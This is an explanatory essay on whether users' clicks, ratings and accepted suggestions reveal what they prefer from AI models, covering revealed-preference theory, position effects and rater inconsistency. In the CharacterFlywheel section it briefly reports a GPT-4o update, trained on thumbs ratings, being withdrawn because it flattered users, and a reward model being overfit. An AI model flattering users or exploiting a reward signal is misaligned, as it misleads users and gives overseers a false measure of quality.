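# How reliably users' selections among AI responses show what they prefer

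## What is recorded when a user selects an AI response

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini record evidence of what their users like. A user picks one of two answers, presses a thumbs-up button, accepts a suggested line of code, or stays with the default model. Each of these is a selection, meaning any recorded act by which a user picks, accepts, rates or keeps an AI response or setting. Developers use selections to rank models, to decide which version to release and to train the next one. In each case, developers infer what users wanted from what they did. Economists have long made similar inferences about consumers, and psychologists have collected many cases in which such inferences are wrong.

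### Two answers and one click

ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to the same message with the line "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." The user reads all or part of each and clicks one.

Google runs a similar comparison in AI Studio, its tool for developers. Under its *Feedback* policy, Google stores the conversation, both responses, the one the user preferred, and technical details such as which model wrote it. The user can add a comment, but without one the record may not include a reason for the choice.

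Different experiences can end in the same click. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a ChatGPT user complained of having to choose between two answers that differed only in whether the first word had a capital letter, and at other times between two wrong answers. Another post, *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, objects to narrow side-by-side boxes that cut off the text, which makes careful comparison harder. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* describes a user who deletes the chat when the question appears. These few complaints don't show how common such problems are, and people who are happy with a feature seldom post about it, but they do show that "preferred the first response" sometimes describes a user who saw no difference or thought both answers were bad.

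### The main kinds of selection

Some voting screens accept more kinds of answer than ChatGPT's. Arena is a public website where two unnamed models answer a visitor's prompt and the visitor votes. The site, then called LMArena, told visitors that they might find the two responses tied, or find that neither met their standards. By contrast, *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) gave labelers (people who compare responses to build a dataset) a slider from 1 to 8, which has no midpoint. A labeler who thought the responses were tied had to choose 4 or 5, which the instructions defined as slight preferences for one side or the other. The recorded rating would then show a preference that the labeler may not have had.

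A user giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down sees only one answer, so they can't rate two answers as equal, and doing nothing takes no effort. Most of the difficulty in interpreting these ratings comes from the users who do nothing. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a positive signal, such as a like or a copied answer, as requiring both that the user liked the response and that they acted on it. If either is missing, no positive signal is recorded. An answer without a thumbs-up may therefore have disappointed the user, or the user may have liked it and closed the window without rating it.

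Some people also have reasons unrelated to the answer for not rating it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that clicking thumbs up or thumbs down may allow the entire conversation to be used for training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that conversations rated this way are stored for up to five years.

Programmers select AI responses in the course of writing code. An editor such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot displays a proposed change, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. In Copilot, Escape rejects it. Rejecting a change takes one keystroke, but the programmer then has to write the code by hand. The keypress doesn't record a reason, so a rejection can mean that the code was bad or that the suggestion came at a bad time. Acceptance is also ambiguous, since a programmer can accept a suggestion and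 delete half of it a minute later. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, therefore also measure whether an edit by Cursor's coding agent stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Both measures seem closer to what the programmer wanted than the keypress, because the programmer has had some time by then to find out what the code does.

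Asking for a new answer is probably often a complaint about the old one, but it can also follow a server error. In *Extend*, another forum post, a user reported regularly regenerating responses for that reason. ChatGPT would then display a question about whether the new response was better or worse, even though the user had never seen a first response. Ibrahim, in *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*, described the same problem with a version of the question that also offered "same". That option suits a user who compared two answers and found them equal, but doesn't help one who has seen only one answer. According to a reply in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, the later "Try again" button replaces the old answer, so the user has to compare the new one with a memory.

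A user's choice of model applies to many answers, and often the user never makes that choice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, a router (software that decides which model handles a message) sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model. OpenAI trained the router partly on when users switched models, according to its *GPT-5 system card*. A user who disliked the routing but didn't know how to switch, or didn't bother to, would have looked satisfied. OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on the cheapest plan and gave them a fast model by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Under the October entry for GPT-6 in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users on the free and cheapest plans get one model, Luna, while most paying users get another, Sol, for ordinary chats. A free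 user's long history with Luna is therefore not evidence that they prefer it to Sol.

Finally, users sometimes choose from a list that the assistant itself writes. Claude can interrupt a task to ask, for example, whether a mobile app should be native or cross-platform. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude can ask one to four questions at a time, with two to four options each, and it is up to the app's developer to add an "Other" box for free text. Without the box, a user who wants something else has to pick the nearest option or abandon the question. OpenAI's coding tool Codex proposes the user's next message, which the user can accept by pressing Tab. According to the same OpenAI notes, the feature is on by default and the user can edit the text before sending it. If the user sends it unchanged, the log records the model's wording as the user's request.

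### Where selections go

Arena uses votes to rank models on a public leaderboard. According to its *FAQ*, it turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that scores each option from its pairwise wins and losses. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote and excludes votes from people who already knew them, so a company's reputation can't directly sway the ranking. Companies also enter unreleased models under codenames and can use the votes to help choose which ones to release.

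Other selections serve as measurements in A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with users of the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. For code suggestions the usual measure is the acceptance rate, which can rise even when users accept few or no additional suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report a new model that makes 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, which works out to about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28). GitHub reports a release that cut the rate of suggestions shown by 24.5% and raised acceptance by 26.5%, which, if these are relative changes, means roughly 4% fewer accepted suggestions. Programmers are surely better off with fewer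 bad suggestions interrupting them. Still, most of the gain in acceptance rate could come from withholding suggestions that people would have refused, so a higher rate is weak evidence that they like the remaining ones any better.

Cursor trained its suggestion model directly on users' keypresses. In a simplified version of the rule that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, which is positive whenever *p* exceeds 0.25. Under this rule, a suggestion is worth showing even if seven in ten users would reject it. The 0.25 threshold reflects the company's decision, rather than users', about how much interruption to tolerate.

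Chat assistants mostly learn from selections less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains that developers use recorded preferences as a proxy because nobody can write a precise formula for what people want from an answer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the standard procedure.

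1. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer stores the prompt, the winner and the loser.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give any response a single number. The larger the gap between two responses' numbers, the more confidently the reward model predicts that a person would pick the higher one. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the stored choices as well as they can.
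3. The assistant writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely.

In the third step, the reward model scores responses in place of the people from the first step. If some feature of the responses swayed those people for a bad reason, the reward model will tend to reward that feature in answers that no person compared.

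*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for training the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were, and the main reward model was trained on these rankings. Other models predicted what ordinary users would do, such as give a thumbs-up or continue the chat within ten minutes. The team used these predictions only to choose examples for the assistant to imitate, and did not train it directly on them. One reason was that users often gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer at the end but not to an early clarifying question, so a model of thumbs-ups favoured long answers over useful questions.

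The annotators' rankings could mislead as well. The reward model scored responses from the twelfth version of the assistant higher than the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations. In a week-long A/B test, use then fell by 2.9% among people who used the characters at all. Nie and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, saying that training had pushed the assistant towards kinds of response for which the reward model's scores were unreliable. How much people chat is a debatable measure of what they want, but increasing it was the team's stated goal. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a direct reward in a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days because it flattered users.

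### Four things "preference" can mean

Suppose a student gives an assistant a draft essay and gets back two reviews. One praises the essay's voice and proposes a stronger last line. The other points out that the third paragraph contradicts the first. The student has explicitly told the assistant before to be critical, but selects the review that praises the essay.

A developer would infer from the choice that the student prefers the flattering review. This is the student's *revealed preference*. A *stated preference* is what a person reports when asked, apart from any actual choice, and the student's is for criticism. A *reflective preference* is what the student would choose with the relevant facts and time to consider them. A student who knew that the examiner would spot the contradiction, and who had an hour to spare, would presumably choose the critical review.

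An *induced preference* is a choice or liking that the interface or the assistant produced and that the user would not otherwise have had. The student's click would count as induced if the student would have chosen the critical review had it appeared on the other side of the screen, or if the student came to want praise only after ten messages in which the assistant called the draft brilliant. The click alone doesn't show whether it was induced, because it doesn't record what the same student would have done in front of a different screen.

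The example doesn't quite show that the click is the least trustworthy of the four. People may say they want criticism because it seems respectable to want it. A student with no time to rewrite an essay due tomorrow morning might think carefully and still prefer the encouragement. An induced preference needn't be bad for the user either, since a layout that steered students towards the critical review would also produce one.

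In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries in late 2023 and asked how important it was that an AI model have qualities such as being factual, creative and safe. Most of them then talked with several models, rated the responses, and reported how much each of the same qualities had mattered in choosing their favourite. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly. Part of the explanation may be statistical, since the later ratings bunched near the top of the scale, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. The later answers were also self-reports, so the study compares what people said in general with what they said about a choice they had just made. Kirk and colleagues avoid the term "revealed preference" for their ratings because economists use it for a set of assumptions that let one infer preferences from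 choices. Inferring a preference from a click also requires such assumptions.

A student who selects a response containing praise may have opened the assistant hoping for reassurance, or may have started to want it while reading the praise. The developer would store the same prompt, selected response and rejected response in both cases, so the record doesn't show whether the student wanted reassurance before seeing the responses.

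## How a preference is inferred from a choice

A developer who takes a click on the left-hand response to mean that the user prefers it is making at least four assumptions:

1. The user has a ranking of the two responses.
2. The user knows what the responses are, which in practice means having read both and understood them well enough to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.
3. The user clicks the response that ranks higher, rather than whichever click makes the question go away fastest.
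4. The display makes no difference, so the user would have clicked the same response on the other side of the screen.

Any of these can fail without the log showing it. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order, and chooses A because he ignores the contents and likes taking the top file. An observer would wrongly conclude that he prefers candidate A. In a more extreme example, a person has clear desires but follows a bad rule of thumb and always chooses the option that satisfies those desires least. An observer who trusted the choices would get this person's preferences exactly backwards.

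### Consistent choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study consumers through their purchases, without measuring their satisfaction. If a shopper could afford either of two baskets of goods and bought the first, the shopper has revealed a preference for the first. This only works if the shopper is consistent, which means that, leaving ties aside, someone who picks A when B is available never picks B when A is available. Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

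If an observer could see what a person chose from every possible menu of options, some ranking would fit those choices exactly when no two of them directly contradicted each other. AI voting screens mostly offer menus of two, though, and with pairs alone this condition is too weak to guarantee a ranking. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives the example of a person who picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No two of these choices directly contradict each other, but no ranking fits all three. A developer with only pairwise data therefore has to assume that there are no such cycles.

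Even perfectly consistent choices may not show what a person prefers. Someone who always takes the top file from a pile kept in alphabetical order will pick A over B, B over C and A over C. These choices pass every test of consistency, but an observer who inferred a ranking from them would mistake the order of the pile for the person's preferences.

Chat users seldom see the same pair of responses twice, because the assistant writes new ones for each prompt. This means developers can rarely check whether a particular user's choices are consistent, so they pool the choices of many users and look for a pattern that holds on average.

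### Choices with noise

Pooled choices always conflict to some extent, and random utility theory is the standard way to handle these conflicts. It goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's research on food preferences in the 1920s. The theory gives each option a fixed score, its utility, and adds a random error each time someone chooses. The person picks the option with the higher total. The errors stand for passing moods, lapses of attention and anything else that varies from one choice to the next.

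If the errors are independent and follow a particular lopsided bell curve (the Gumbel distribution), the result is the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses for its leaderboard. Writing uA and uB for the two scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. With a gap of 0, each response wins half the time. With a gap of 0.8, A wins 69% of the time, and with a gap of 2 it wins 88%. A developer runs the calculation in reverse. If 690 of 1,000 users choose A, the estimated gap is the natural logarithm of 690/310, which is 0.8. (This quantity, the logarithm of wins over losses, is called the log-odds.)

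The model also makes predictions that a developer can check. If A scores 0.8 higher than B, and B scores 0.5 higher than another response, C, then A should score 1.3 higher than C and win about 79% of the votes against it. If A wins only 60%, a single score for each response doesn't adequately describe how people choose.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more general version, called Boltzmann rationality, in which a number β multiplies the utilities. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they pick the better option more reliably. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the one above. The probability of each choice depends only on β times the gap in utility, so an estimated gap of 0.8 could come from a small difference in quality that users judge carefully or a large one that they judge carelessly. It could also come from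 a population in which 69% of users would always choose A and the rest never would. The size of an estimated gap is therefore hard to interpret as strength of preference.

In all three cases, though, A still wins for a good reason. Random errors have little effect on which response comes out ahead because they favour neither side. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that models with only random errors leave out the systematic ways people depart from their preferences, for example because of how the options are framed.

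### When one response always appears first

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice. The order of names on a ballot is one of their examples, and the default that an online shop sets is another. In AI products the obvious case is the order of two responses. Write *d* for the quality gap, uA − uB, and *b* for the advantage of appearing first, measured on the same scale. When A appears first:

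P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*d* + *b*)))

Suppose A always appears first and 69% of users choose it. The developer learns only that *d* + *b* = 0.8. Here are four combinations of *d* and *b* that give this sum, each with the share of users who would choose A if it appeared second. In that position, the position effect counts against A, so the exponent contains *d* − *b* instead.

| Quality gap *d* | Position effect *b* | A's share when first | A's share when second |
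|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 69% | 40% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 69% | 31% |
| −0.4 | 1.2 | 69% | 17% |

A is clearly better in the first row, and position has no effect. Most users choose A in the last row even though B is better.

More votes of the same kind don't help the developer tell the four rows apart. They only narrow the margin of error on the sum, from about 0.13 either way with 1,000 votes to about 0.004 with a million. Any given record of votes has exactly the same probability under all four rows, so no better analysis of these votes would help either, including training a larger reward model on them.

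The developer can separate *d* from *b* by also showing B first to some users. If 40% of them choose A, the log-odds are −0.4, so *d* − *b* = −0.4. Together with *d* + *b* = 0.8, this gives *d* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, the values in the second row. The calculation assumes that position helps B as much as it helps A, which is plausible if the two responses look alike.

Shuffling the order of the responses at random, but leaving order out of the analysis, only partly corrects for position effects. Neither response gets an unfair advantage, but a strong position effect still makes real differences in quality look small. For example, a quality gap of 0.5 would give A 62% of the votes if position had no influence. With a position effect of 3, which is very large, A wins 97% of the votes when it is first and 8% when it is second. The average is about 52%, and a developer who looked only at that average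 would estimate the gap at 0.09.

The algebra is the same for any feature that always accompanies one option, such as being the default. But a developer has to decide which features are frames, which isn't always obvious. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the feature would still matter if someone else made the choice on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when somebody else chooses it, so colour is a property of the car. By this test the side of the screen is a frame, since a user who simply received the left-hand response would not care where it had appeared. Length is a property of the response, because the user has to read it whoever chose it.

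The difficulty of separating preferences from habits of choice goes well beyond the effect of a response's position. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a rule favouring simpler explanations is not enough to distinguish people who pursue what they want from people who want the opposite and act against it. Nobody believes that people consistently act against what they want, but the reason for rejecting that theory has to come from something other than their choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. If so, a choice that someone thought about for longer is stronger evidence of what they prefer, and a quick click on the first response may be a reasonable way to save effort.

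### What follows when a choice flips

A user may choose response A when A appears first and response B when B appears first. Economists have proposed several interpretations of such a reversal, which lead to different conclusions about what the user prefers.

Salant and Rubinstein would keep the frame (here, the order of the responses) in the data and try to work out how the user chooses. A developer who discarded the order would see the user sometimes pick A and sometimes B, and would probably infer indifference. They show that this inference can be wrong with the example of a person who takes the first option that is good enough. If both responses are good enough, this person picks whichever comes first, so the two look tied even if the person would get more out of one of them. The person would therefore benefit from having the better response listed first.

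They also analyse a person who considers only the first few options that catch their attention and picks the best of those. A ranking fitted to this person's choices across all frames places A above B only if A is both better and more noticeable. Attention and preference affect the ranking in exactly the same way, so an observer who has only the ranking can't tell them apart. An observer who also knows how many options the person considered can. Choices made after considering one option show what the person notices first, and choices made after considering both show what they prefer. To apply this to a voting screen, the developer would need some way to distinguish users who read one response from those who read both.

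Bernheim and Rangel use a more cautious rule, under which A counts as better than B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, in any frame the analyst accepts as a fair guide. If the choice changes with the order of the responses, neither counts as better. Testing more frames can remove rankings but not add them, so a developer who tried every font and screen size might end up with very few ranked pairs.

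Their remedy is to exclude choices for which there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by traffic from the right. These visitors do not want to be hit, so an analyst should disregard what they do when looking the wrong way and consider what they do when they notice the traffic. Similarly, if a developer saw in a log that a user had clicked A before B finished loading, the developer would have good grounds to drop that click. If every remaining choice favoured B, B would be better and the click on A would be a mistake.

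Bernheim and Rangel are wary of inferring a preference from the more frequent choice, because an analyst can invent endless trivial variations of a screen and the count depends on which ones are included. The concern is fair, but their requirement that B never be chosen over A is too strict for noisy data. Under the Bradley–Terry model every response wins occasionally, and a single misclick could leave a pair unranked. Their rule could be adapted to require that A win a majority in both orders. A would pass with shares of 80% and 60%, but not with the 69% and 40% from the table, although the calculation with a position term put A ahead by 0.2.

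Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, add assumptions so that they can infer a preference. They start from a case where the preference is obvious, use it to identify the mistake, and correct for that mistake where the preference is unclear. Their example is a person who has just seen a coin land heads three times. One bet pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and another pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. The person takes the second, although its average payoff is $2.50 lower. After three tails, the same person bets on heads. If we assume that people want money regardless of how coins land, these choices imply that the person believes a streak makes the other side more likely.

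Now the person, again after three heads, prefers getting four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to getting five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Under the theory, the person accepts less fruit to get oranges in the case they wrongly think is likelier, so they must like oranges more than apples. Without the theory, the choice would look like an odd wish for less fruit. Kőszegi and Rabin's point is that behaviour can reveal a preference without implementing it.

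A developer could do something similar by showing users two identical responses. Nobody can prefer one copy to the other, so if 65% choose the first, the position effect is about 0.6. Subtracting this from the 0.8 in the earlier example leaves a quality gap of 0.2, even if A had always appeared first. This assumes that position matters as much when the responses differ. It may well matter more when they are identical, since users have nothing else to base their choice on, and the subtraction would then remove too much.

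This approach is less useful for one user who flips once in each direction. It implies that position outweighed whatever preference the user had, and that one of the two clicks was probably a mistake, but it doesn't identify which one. Bernheim and Rangel's method leaves many pairs without a score, so a developer who needs one for every pair will be tempted to use Kőszegi and Rabin's. That seems reasonable as long as the developer tests the added assumption. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, a 2008 chapter by Kőszegi and Rabin, points out that the standard method also depends on assumptions that choices can't confirm.

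### Whether choice is the right kind of evidence

One such assumption is that people care only about the option they get, not the ones they could have had. Someone who takes candy when there is also an apple might have been happier if only the apple had been on offer, because there would have been no temptation to resist. Similarly, the student with the draft essay might choose praise every time it appears and still be better off with an assistant that offered only criticism. Kőszegi and Rabin show that this can't be determined from any number of choices, because praise is available whenever the student chooses between the reviews.

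Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for an AI assistant, even if a developer could measure the preferences perfectly. One reason is that people prefer things because of what they value, and a ranking doesn't record those values. A developer who knows only that a user chose the shorter of two answers can't tell whether the user was in a hurry or thought the longer one was padded, and so can't predict which answer they would want tomorrow. People may also be unable to rank some options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A user who can't rank two responses still has to pick one if the voting screen has only two buttons, and if such users split evenly, the Bradley–Terry model scores the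 responses as equal.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. People with few opportunities may stop wanting what they can't have, so satisfying their remaining preferences can be a poor way to help them. By the same reasoning, users who had only ever had mediocre assistants might be content with mediocre answers, and their choices would make those answers look better than they are.

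The usual argument for relying on choices is that the alternatives are worse. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices can guide decisions about a person's welfare "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". An analyst who overrules a person's choices needs another measure of what is good for that person, and many economists distrust such measures. People are also more likely to have to give something up to make a choice than to make a report. Someone who only said that tails was due might be repeating a proverb, but the person who gave up $2.50 on average to bet on it probably believed it.

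How well this defence works for AI depends on the selection. A programmer who accepts a bad code suggestion has to live with it or fix it, but a visitor voting on a public leaderboard loses nothing by choosing badly, and a paid labeler may never use either response. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class the comparisons used in RLHF as stated preferences. They add that labelers are usually judging something narrower than what they themselves want, such as how well a response follows the instructions. Developers typically use votes like these to train reward models. The votes may be sincere, but this defence gives little reason to trust them more than answers to a survey question.

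The objection is more convincing about the goal than about the evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to meet standards suited to their role, such as respecting the user's values and not pretending to know the answer to a hard personal choice. They still expect developers to use human judgments to help teach these standards. A labeler asked which response is more helpful can favour the one on the left just as easily as a user asked which one they like. If the more helpful-looking response always appeared on the left, the developer would again learn only *d* + *b*, with *d* now standing for the gap in judged helpfulness.

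## Whether users have a stable preference to reveal

Correcting for the position of a response helps only if the user has a preference that position could distort. Some users may have none, and pick a response just because they were asked to. They might pick the other one if asked again tomorrow. Social scientists have studied answers like these since the 1960s, often by asking people the same question twice.

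### Why people change their answers

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the survey answers that the same people had given at different times. On several political issues, their earlier answers were little help in predicting their later ones. Converse thought many of them had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review this research and argue that much of the data behind RLHF may have the same problem. They also say that people without an opinion may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the distribution of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

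In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people contradicted themselves systematically when evaluating bets. Offered two bets, many people chose the one with a good chance of a small prize over the one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second. If these people had no opinion, their contradictions would not lean so regularly in one direction. A common interpretation is that choosing makes people think about the chance of winning, while naming a price makes them think about the money. Slovic later argued that people often answer with a constructed preference, which they build as they respond from whatever the question brings to mind.

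Suppose a user compares a short explanation of mortgages with a long one, and picks the short one on Monday and the long one on Thursday. One choice may have been a slip, which is random error. The user may have been thinking about clarity on Monday and thoroughness on Thursday, and constructed a different preference each time. They may not care about either explanation. Or they may have read "better" as "easier to follow" the first time and "more accurate" the second. They would then have answered two different questions, and may have had a firm preference on each.

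A developer should treat these cases differently. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. There is nothing to learn from a non-attitude. If people read the question differently, the developer should rewrite it. Asking the same question again may not expose the problem, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent answers, and so will a colleague who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the instructions lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, even though the annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task.

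### Similar items, different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, people rated AI responses with a slider whose hidden scale ran from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The team used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of near-duplicates rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

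Both figures include pairs that people may have had good reason to rate differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, so in about half the person could have preferred one response to the other. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons involve prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged to differ in harm, such as a question about how a school records grades and one about which personal details it keeps on pupils.

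The other 281 comparisons in PluriHarms are more informative, because a researcher judged the prompts equivalent. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. Only one researcher judged equivalence, though, and a rater could reasonably find one of the wordings more alarming.

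The team then sorted the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs with the same prompt, response and model by cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes. In one of these, someone rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100, and nothing about the reply seems to justify all three ratings. They classed 14 as constructed preferences, including ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. Four looked like confusion about the task, such as when one person gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt. The team counted the last case as a real but unsettled preference.

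These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 cases because the ratings conflicted, which leaves out every identical pair that people rated consistently. They also assigned the categories themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other pleasantries as non-attitudes, and take this as support for their categories. That reasoning is partly circular, because they assigned the categories partly by type of content.

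Some of the repeated ratings may also have been made at the same time. *PRISM-X*, a follow-up study by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports that after the opening message, PRISM showed people two responses from the same model to each new message. Several of the 44 prompts read like remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as a thank-you for helpful advice. If the model wrote the same text twice, the person would have rated two identical responses side by side, and might have moved one slider just to have a favourite. That would still be a non-attitude, but one encouraged by the interface, and it would be little evidence of whether people's opinions last.

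Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the verdicts a developer would get. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to random selections of that person's ratings, and split people at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether a prompt's harm exceeded 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did, but they don't explain how the percentage follows from these counts.

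The measure of inconsistency is debatable because it compares ratings of different prompts. Someone who rates every privacy prompt 90 counts as more consistent than someone who rates a mild one 20 and a serious one 90, though the second person may be the more careful rater. This might also help explain why the consistent half is stricter, since people who rate nearly everything in a theme as very harmful have little room to vary. So the result is good evidence that verdicts depend on who rates, but weaker evidence that the people removed had no real opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether removing them would improve a reward model is an open question.

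### Swapped choices that people accept

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if their choice was swapped for the response they had rejected. Fifty participants each saw 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each. After half of these choices, participants saw a single response, labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked why they chose it. Four times per person, it was actually the response they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Petter Johansson and colleagues found a similar rate, 87%, when they swapped photographs of faces in 2005, and they call the effect choice blindness.

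One of Wu's participants chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the participant was then shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

The swaps mainly test memory and attention, so they don't show that the original choices were groundless. A person can pick a response for a good reason and forget its wording within a minute, especially when nothing depends on the choice. The written reasons support this reading. In 69 of the 200 swaps (34.5%), participants gave a reason that fitted the response they had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen and they reported nothing wrong. In 42 (21%) the reason fitted the swapped response, and in 71 (35.5%) it was too vague to tell, as in "Good response. I like it". So in at least a third of cases, people seem to have remembered their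 original reason. Some participants also noticed more than they reported, since nine who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

The 21% are better evidence of construction, because these people found reasons for a choice they had not made. But they may have had different reasons for their original choice, and looked for new ones only because the page showed the other response as their pick. A more direct test would show the same pair again and ask people to choose again. Johansson and colleagues did this with faces and found that the swaps influenced later choices. A swap can apparently change a preference, but this does not show how firm the preference was before.

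The 91% finding matters more for catching labelling mistakes than for estimating how common they are. If a software bug reversed some of the labels, the people who supplied them probably wouldn't notice even if they saw them again. But labelling systems ordinarily store the original click unchanged, so 91% is not an error rate for training data.

Wu ran a separate experiment to test how much reversed labels reduce a reward model's accuracy. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset with about 160,000 training comparisons, trained reward models on the altered data, and tested them on comparisons with the original labels. Accuracy in predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, by 4.5 points with 30% reversed, and by 17.4 points with 50% reversed, which makes the labels random.

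The Bradley–Terry model helps explain why accuracy holds up so well. In the earlier example, 69% of users choose A and the gap in scores is 0.8. Reversing a random 10% of the labels changes A's recorded share to 0.9 × 69% + 0.1 × 31%, or about 65%, and the gap to 0.63. Reversing 30% lowers the share to 58% and the gap to 0.31. A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed, and accuracy depends only on which response is ahead. The shrinking gap is still a loss, though, and a developer who watched only accuracy could easily miss it. In Wu's experiment, the average gap halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller of two reward models, and about 33% for the larger.

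Errors did more harm when they fell on close calls. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from a model trained on clean labels, compared with 20% when Wu reversed the same number of pairs at random. People are probably least reliable on these close pairs. But the experiment probably overstates the damage from guessing, because Wu reversed every close pair, while a person who guesses will be right about half the time.

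### Ratings that disagree with rankings

A close equivalent of Lichtenstein and Slovic's method for AI responses is to ask people to score each response and also to choose between them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for 500 pairs of responses written by Alpaca, an early open model. People rated single responses from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. The preference implied by the ratings matched the direct comparison in only 40.6% of cases.

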